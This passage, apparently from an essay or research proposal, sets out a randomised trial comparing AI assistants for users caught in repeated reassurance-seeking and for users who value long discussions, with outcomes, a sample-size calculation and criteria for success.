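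Passing the paired test would show that an assistant can tell the conversations apart. Researchers would need the second part of the proposal, a randomised trial, to find out whether its replies help anyone. They would recruit people who say they get stuck asking an assistant the same things, and people who use one for long discussions they value. Within each group, they would randomly assign people to the current assistant, one trained on paired dialogues, or one that regularly suggests breaks. Anyone at immediate risk would get care instead of a place in the trial, and clinicians would be on call.

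Participants would use their assistant for four weeks, and researchers would assess them at the end and again eight weeks later. For the worried group, the main outcomes would be anxiety, sleep and how often they sought reassurance from any source, because someone who stops asking the assistant may start asking a relative instead. For those who bring theories, researchers could check whether their confidence had moved closer to what the evidence supports. People in the discussion group would write the best case against their own view, and judges who didn't know which assistant each person had used would mark it. All participants would also say whether, looking back, they were glad the assistant had responded as it did.

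The trial would need about 390 people per assistant within each group, or roughly 2,350 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two assistants. It would need more to allow for dropouts. That is large but feasible. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and a 2025 trial by MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks.

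The trained assistant would succeed only if the worried group did better with it than with the current assistant, and the discussion group did not do worse by more than a small margin fixed in advance. Regular break suggestions might fail both tests. Similar messages stopped very few gamblers, and someone five months into an argument about free will would have to dismiss one every evening.
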